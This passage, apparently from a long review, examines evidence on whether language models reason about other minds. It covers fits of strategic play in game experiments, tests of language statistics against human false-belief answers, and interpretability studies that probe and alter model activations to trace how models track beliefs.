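Sohail and colleagues tested three of the language models with both an ordinary prompt and one that first asked the model to predict the employer's choice. They gave GPT-5 only the ordinary prompt because it already reasons before answering.

| Player | Best-fitting strategy | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| People | Second-order | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 | Second-order | 53.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 37.1% |
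| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Second-order | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | First-order | 50.2% |
| Gemini | Fixed rate | 28.4% |
| Gemini, asked to predict | Second-order | 44.8% |

Asking for a prediction helped every model that had the option, and Sohail and colleagues conclude that it led to more sophisticated reasoning. But the prompt almost describes first-order play, since it asks the model to predict the opponent's choice, and that prediction determines the best reply. Unsurprisingly, DeepSeek's choices began to look like first-order play.

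GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Gemini's choices fitted second-order play, yet it won fewer rounds than random choices would have. This doesn't refute the fit, because a player can have false beliefs about an opponent, but it does mean that a strategy higher in the table's hierarchy need not come with a better understanding of the employer.

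The strategy that wins the comparison can still describe the player poorly. To check this, Sohail and colleagues simulated players that used each winning strategy. For people, the simulated players worked, switched and won about as often as the real ones. The match was poor for DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt, which worked in 1.4% of rounds, while the simulated reward learner worked in 66%. Reward learning had still fit DeepSeek's choices better than the other three strategies did.

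GPT-5's result is more puzzling because the simulated second-order player won and worked about as often as GPT-5 did, but switched actions in only 42.6% of rounds, compared with 53.1% for GPT-5. The second-order term is supposed to explain switching after success, so something else may also have made GPT-5 alternate.

### Adapting to different opponents

Sohail and colleagues used rock, paper, scissors to test whether players adapt to an opponent's sophistication. A level-0 program follows the frequencies of its own past moves. A level-1 program predicts a level-0 player's move and chooses the move that beats it, and a level-2 program does the same against a level-1 player. The best reply is to play one level above the opponent. Each person played 40 rounds against each program.

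A strategy that estimates the opponent's level and responds to it, taken from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026), best fitted both people and DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked DeepSeek for a prediction, a simpler strategy, first-order play, fitted best. In the inspection game, the same request had moved DeepSeek up from reward learning to first-order play. In both games, DeepSeek ended up with roughly the strategy that the prompt describes.

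The adaptive strategy fitted GPT-5's choices about as well as another strategy that also reasons about what the opponent will do. The adaptive strategy has five parameters and the other has three, so the penalty for extra parameters decided between them. Parsimony was used here to choose between two kinds of mentalizing, and no lower-level explanation came close.

GPT-5 earned more than people and DeepSeek against every program, and it was the only player to do better as its opponents became more sophisticated. To test whether it was adapting, Sohail and colleagues returned to the adaptive strategy, which estimates in each round the level the player seems to be facing. By this measure, GPT-5 mostly played one level above each opponent. For people, this pattern was clear only against the level-0 program.

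There are several reasons not to make too much of this:

- The analysis left out 45% of rounds, in which no estimate of the opponent's level exceeded 50%.
- Players who adapted more did not reliably score higher once Sohail and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.
- Each GPT-5 agent met only one opponent, and the researchers combined three agents into one "participant", so GPT-5 never had to adjust when its opponent changed.
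- GPT-5 had the last ten rounds written in its prompt, while people had to remember them.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about the same game. They had a system called AlphaEvolve write thousands of candidate programs and test them on recorded games, rather than choosing the rival strategies themselves. They picked the simplest program whose typical probability for the actual moves was within 0.005 of the best. For people, GPT-5.1, two Gemini models and a smaller OpenAI model, the chosen program was always first-order. It tallied the opponent's past moves but did not allow for the opponent doing the same. The stronger language models beat people because they kept more detailed tallies, such as which move usually followed which.

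Many of Wang and colleagues' opponents followed fixed patterns, so second-order reasoning would often have been useless against them. This could explain why the studies differ, but the rule for choosing between explanations also matters. In the inspection game, second-order play improves on the fixed-rate strategy's predictions of people's choices by only 0.003, so people would count as players who learn nothing under Wang and colleagues' margin. GPT-5's improvement of 0.043 would easily exceed that margin. It would be odd to conclude that people learn nothing, which suggests that a small gain in prediction is a poor guide to whether a process exists. The gain may be small only because the player's choices are noisy.

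### What a good fit proves

The second-order equation models what the employer expects, but computing it requires only past choices. P is the employer's last choice, Q is the player's own last choice, and both p and q depend on earlier choices of the same kind. In the worked round, the second-order term adds 0.24 to p after the player works, but it would have subtracted 0.06 if the player had shirked. A player who habitually leaned towards shirking after working could therefore make much the same choices without considering the employer's expectations.

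None of the four strategies combines first-order play with such a habit, so the comparison cannot rule out that combination. This is the logical problem from the debate about chimpanzees, now arising in a numerical comparison. A language model with the last ten rounds in its prompt has all the information it needs to follow such a habit.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, point out that fits like these compare accounts of behaviour but do not necessarily identify the language model's computation. They tried a more direct test with a game of hide-and-seek, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability each one assigned to the language model choosing either option.

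A second-order player needs an estimate of this number, and Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for it. Its answers were less accurate than answering 50% every time (a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013). In a related test, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 67% of decisions when it used its own estimates and 96% when the researchers supplied the correct ones, so it was evidently much better at using an opponent's belief than at inferring one. The game and the model were different from those in the GPT-5 study, and a model may track something that it can't report. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that the q in GPT-5's best-fitting equation corresponds to anything GPT-5 was estimating.

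There is better evidence that people consider what an opponent expects. Hsieh and colleagues asked players about their strategies afterwards, and those with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region often linked to mentalizing, reported trying to influence the opponent. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play against mentalizing programs, but told them either that they were playing each other or that they were gambling as in a casino. People won when they thought the game was social and lost when they thought it was gambling. There is no obvious reason why a habit of alternating would depend on how the game was described.

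Researchers could try the same thing with language models by describing the employer as a slot machine and keeping the payoffs the same. If second-order play still fitted best, habit would become a more plausible explanation. If it stopped fitting, the result would be harder to interpret, because new wording may change a language model's choices for many reasons.

### Language statistics as an explanation of human answers

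A language model can also serve as the lower-level explanation. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* whether people's answers to false-belief stories could come from the statistics of language, the patterns in which words tend to occur together. They used 41 language models to estimate those statistics.

The stories were the same 192 passages that Rivière and colleagues used, including those about David, Marta and the wine. In an earlier study, 613 people had each completed one passage with a location. For every passage, Trott and colleagues calculated how strongly each model favoured the original location over the new one:

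log odds = ln Pr(original location) − ln Pr(new location)

They then predicted the human answers from these log odds and the wording of the passage, and tested whether adding information about whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions. If language statistics fully explained the human answers, this information would add nothing. Instead, it greatly improved the predictions with every model, raising ln L by at least about 62. Under AIC, a gain of more than 1 is enough to justify the extra parameter.

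Only 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their log odds reliably shifted towards the new location when the character had seen the move. The models answered 56.4% of the passages correctly on average, and the best answered 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

The word "thinks" made people, and many of the models, more likely to give the original location. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could in principle account for the effect of "thinks" on people, but not for the effect of what the character knew.

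The models' results show that a system can acquire an effect of this size from text, but not that people acquire it the same way. Someone who reads that David "thinks" the wine is in the garage might reason about the writer's mind, wondering why the writer didn't say "knows" and inferring that the writer believes David is wrong. Trott and colleagues suggest that the association between "thinks" and being wrong may instead have become a convention. That seems at least as likely, but we can't tell from the size of the effect which explanation is right.

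The result about the character's knowledge has a similar limit. It shows that people's answers depend on something these models capture badly, but that could be an access rule such as "people look for an object where they last saw it."

The sample also leaves out the models most likely to match people. The 41 models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Olmo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, and the largest had about 32 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues separately tested seven larger models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but they scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, and none accounted for the human effect. The study included no reasoning models or leading closed models, such as GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Trott and colleagues excluded closed models because developers disclose too little about their training.

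Current models might well exceed 82.7% on these passages, since Claude Opus 5.5 got every set of beliefs right in Yin and colleagues' scheduling task. Even if such a model's log odds fully accounted for the human effect, that would not show that people need only language statistics, because a model could learn from text to track what characters believe. Its answers would then come from language statistics in the sense that it learned from nothing else, but they would not be a lower-level explanation of what people do.

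## Evidence from inside the model

A model's answers to ordinary false-belief stories, however many it is given, can't show whether it works out beliefs or follows the rule "people look for an object where they last saw it". But researchers can inspect and alter every step of a language model's processing, which they can't do with chimpanzees or children. As a model reads, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these activations, or change them and see whether the answer changes.

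### Reading out and intervening

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether Sally knows where the marble is, from a model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models with 7 billion parameters and trained probes on their activations. The probes could distinguish what a character believed from what an omniscient reader would believe. This bears on the non-merging criterion because it suggests the models represented the two views separately.

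However, a successful probe shows only that information is present, and a model may never use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A network receives three numbers and has three internal units. The first unit adds the first two numbers, the second adds all three, and the third copies the last number. The network outputs the second unit's value. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 4, the units hold 3, 7 and 4, and the output is 7. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit, but replacing the 3 in that unit with 100 would not change the output, which depends only on the second unit.

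Only altering a model's activations can show that the model uses the information in them. Zhu and colleagues therefore also altered the activations their probes had identified, and this changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on.

Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, altered the activations of Google's Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Using probes, they then found more activity related to emotion and less related to some kinds of analysis, and concluded that emotional understanding mediates the model's theory of mind. But they did not change the emotional activity by itself, so its increase could be a side effect of the alteration rather than a cause of the higher accuracy.

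### How a model answers a question about Carla

The most detailed causal study is *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. A model asked what Carla believes the cup contains should answer "coffee", but if asked what Bob believes, it should answer "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

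They propose that the model answers the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to coffee's own label. This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the end of the prompt. Attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, finds the drink with matching labels and retrieves that drink's label, "second drink".
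4. It uses this label to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

The last two steps are "lookbacks". In each, a label at the end of the prompt points to an earlier place with the same label.

To test this, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a second story into the original. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". When they copied the final token's activations after layer 56 of the 80 layers in Llama 3 70B, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tried. This is unsurprising, since the model has already found the word by then.

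Copying the same token's activations between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The four steps predict this mistake, which word association gives no obvious reason to expect. At that stage the final token carries only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

Another experiment tested the binding in step 2. The second story had the same two sentences in reverse order, and the researchers copied activations between identical words, from "beer" to "beer" and from "coffee" to "coffee". Copying them between layers 33 and 38 made the model answer with the other drink. The words were the same, so the change must have come from the order labels attached to them.

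### What changes when Bob can see Carla

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model forms another label at that sentence to record who can observe whom. Later tokens carry a copy of this visibility label, which attention uses to return to the sentence and retrieve the information the model needs to extend Bob's beliefs to include Carla's cup.

Prakash and colleagues tested language models on pairs of stories, one in which Bob could observe Carla and one in which he could not. They copied activations from the first story into the second and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee".

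| Activations copied | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two changes worked only when made together. This fits a lookback, because replacing only the label or only the pointer would leave them mismatched.

It is less clear what the model fetches. Prakash and colleagues speculate that it is Carla's order label, which would let the model look up her drink. But in a story with two characters, the drink of the person Bob can see is always the other drink, so a much cruder process could give the same answer. In stories with three characters, none of the three models they tested consistently answered the visibility questions correctly. This makes it doubtful that the models had a general way of working out what one person learns by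 watching another.

Only three of the 15 models scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences. With the sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 92%, Qwen2.5-14B 91% and Llama 3.1 405B 97%. The interventions gave similar results in all three.

### Belief tracking or an access rule

The experiments are strong evidence that the model isn't relying on recall or word association, because the order labels work the same way whatever the names, objects and drinks are. A correlation with the world state would not explain the results either, because the cup contains coffee in both versions of the story, but the model's answer about Bob depends on the visibility label.

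One could call the mechanism belief tracking because the model links contents to characters and uses those links to answer questions about what each character believes. This might satisfy the looser definition that Butterfill and Apperly describe. However, none of the questions are about what Bob will do, so the stories don't test whether the model connects these beliefs to actions.

The mechanism also looks very much like an access rule carried out by pointers. When nobody can see anyone else, what Carla believes is in the cup is what she put there, and a model could use the bound labels to answer a question about either. The prompt also includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. No character in these stories has a false belief, since each one is either right about a container or has no belief about it.

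One reply is that human mentalizing must also consist of simpler steps. No single neuron attributes a belief to Sally, so a full account of how a child does so would eventually describe processes that do not themselves attribute beliefs. If finding such processes were enough to rule out mentalizing, it would rule it out in humans too.

This reply is right that a mechanism built from labels and pointers could still mentalize. A calculator adds by switching circuits on and off, but the same circuits could also look up answers in a stored table, so the simplicity of the parts is not evidence for or against mentalizing. The evidence has to come from what the steps compute together. In the restaurant stories, they compute what each character did or could observe, which is all an access rule needs. The case for mentalizing would be stronger if the same mechanism could also represent a character's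 false belief and combine it with a desire, for example to predict that Bob will serve the wrong drink to a customer he wants to please.

Prakash and colleagues found signs of lookbacks on BigToM, a test that includes false beliefs. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories are too irregular for most of the interventions.

### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on stories in which a character can hold a false belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed with it in 99% of cases. They varied the order of the sentences so that the model could not succeed by always giving the last colour mentioned.

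The researchers used a simpler text to find out how models keep beliefs apart from reality. In it, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. They found two mechanisms. A "value slot" holds a colour, and a "router", located at the question, determines whether the model reports the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

The slot does not separate belief from reality, since activations that controlled the answer about Anna's belief controlled the answer about reality almost as well. Yet a probe on the same word could perfectly classify whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, so someone relying on the probe would have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

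To test the router, the researchers copied activations from a text describing someone's belief about a different object in a third colour. The model then switched from the cup's real colour to Anna's colour in every case and never gave the third colour. Removing the router's activity from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model reduced its accuracy on the belief questions from 96% to zero. These results are good evidence that the model uses a separation between the two views, as the non-merging criterion requires.

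But the separation may have little to do with minds. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers looked at texts in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in a hypothetical situation or in the past. A router trained on one kind of context also worked on the others. On a scale from 0 for random activations to 1 for full control, its average scores in three models were between 0.71 and 0.89.

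The router handles yesterday's colours as well as Anna's belief, which counts against the models having theory of mind in the strict sense. That definition requires understanding representations as such, and yesterday's colours represent nothing. The router seems to need only to keep track of which colour goes with which context. A sceptic could also say that the models treat Anna's belief like the Polaroid in Zaitchik's puzzle, but this is a weaker objection because a picture is a representation too. However, these models had only about 3 billion parameters. In the first paper, models of that size could not reliably work out what Carol thought from what she had seen, so larger models may treat beliefs differently.

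*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied an even smaller model, Pythia-1B, and found different components for a person's belief and for the facts. The prompts stated that James believes something false, such as that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. Disabling one attention head cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The text states what James believes, so the model can copy it, and losing access to the facts would make copying easier.

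### When a model answers an easier question

Interventions can also confirm a lower-level explanation. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote nested belief questions in which each added layer depends on a different event. They then blocked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from attending to one paragraph of the story at a time as the models answered.

When the models answered correctly, they depended mostly on the paragraph that settles the full question. Hiding that paragraph typically reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 18 million in Gemma and 180,000 in Qwen. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shallower question reduced it by less than a factor of two.

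Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shallower question. Asked what Ana thinks Ben thinks Cleo thinks, a model might report what Ana thinks Ben thinks. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's mistakes on fourth-order questions and 50% of Qwen's. In most of these mistakes, hiding the paragraph for the shallower question had the largest effect, and hiding the paragraph for the full question had almost none. He et al. had inferred from GPT-4's answers that it was simplifying nested questions, and these interventions show that Gemma and Qwen do so.

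The same tendency to answer with a shallower belief or the object's real location explains some of the models' correct answers. On nested questions where either shortcut gave the right answer, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56%. Where neither did, both scored 10%.

### Components shared with pragmatic reasoning

A shortcut usually works on only one kind of test. The rule "choose the last container mentioned", for example, does not help a model decide whether a remark is ironic. If the same parts of a model support both tasks, it is harder to explain each success by a separate shortcut.

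Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for such parts. They compared theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, average scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did.

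The researchers applied a method from brain imaging to 20 of these models. They recorded each model's activations while it read pairs of contrasting texts. In one text, someone moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the question is where he will look for them. In the other, a printed bus timetable has gone out of date, and the question is what is printed on it. Units that responded differently to the two kinds of text were candidates for supporting theory of mind. The researchers set these units, at most 1% of the total, to zero. For comparison, they also disabled an equal number of units that had shown little difference.

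Disabling the candidate units lowered theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores more than disabling the comparison units did, but it did not clearly lower scores on the general language tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share components.

The evidence is weaker than it may sound. Disabling the candidate units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical analysis, but this was only 0.06 more than disabling the comparison units, so much of the harm may come from disabling any units. The researchers had also predicted that pragmatics would suffer clearly more than general language, but it did not. Disabling units chosen with texts about communication, which one would expect to matter most for pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect.

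Disabling the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where things are, about as much as it harmed the other two abilities. Shared components are therefore evidence against the view that the model relies on unrelated shortcuts, but not against the view that it relies on a single lower-level ability that both kinds of test need.

Such damage can impair more than theory-of-mind performance. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered about 0.001% of a model's parameters, which made it much worse at false-belief tasks but also worse at repeating a text and at a general knowledge test. The parameters were closely tied to how the model tracks word positions, which it needs for almost everything.

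### Small models and short stories

All these interventions require a copy of the model, so outside researchers can't perform them on the strongest systems, which their developers keep private. When You and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, they could only record the answers. The largest model in any of these studies is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, and most of the models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

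The models also answered without writing out any reasoning. Four leading models averaged about 60% on fourth-order questions when You and colleagues let them reason, compared with 20% without reasoning. A reasoning model can write down what Bob believes and reread it later, so part of the mechanism may be in the text it produces. None of these studies traced that process.

The stories are short and artificial, and Prakash and colleagues analysed only those where the model answered correctly. The same lookbacks appeared in both Llama and Qwen models, which is some reason to expect them in other models. But even within Llama 3 70B, the labels occupied different parts of the activations in BigToM than in the restaurant stories, so an intervention that works on one set of stories may not work on another.
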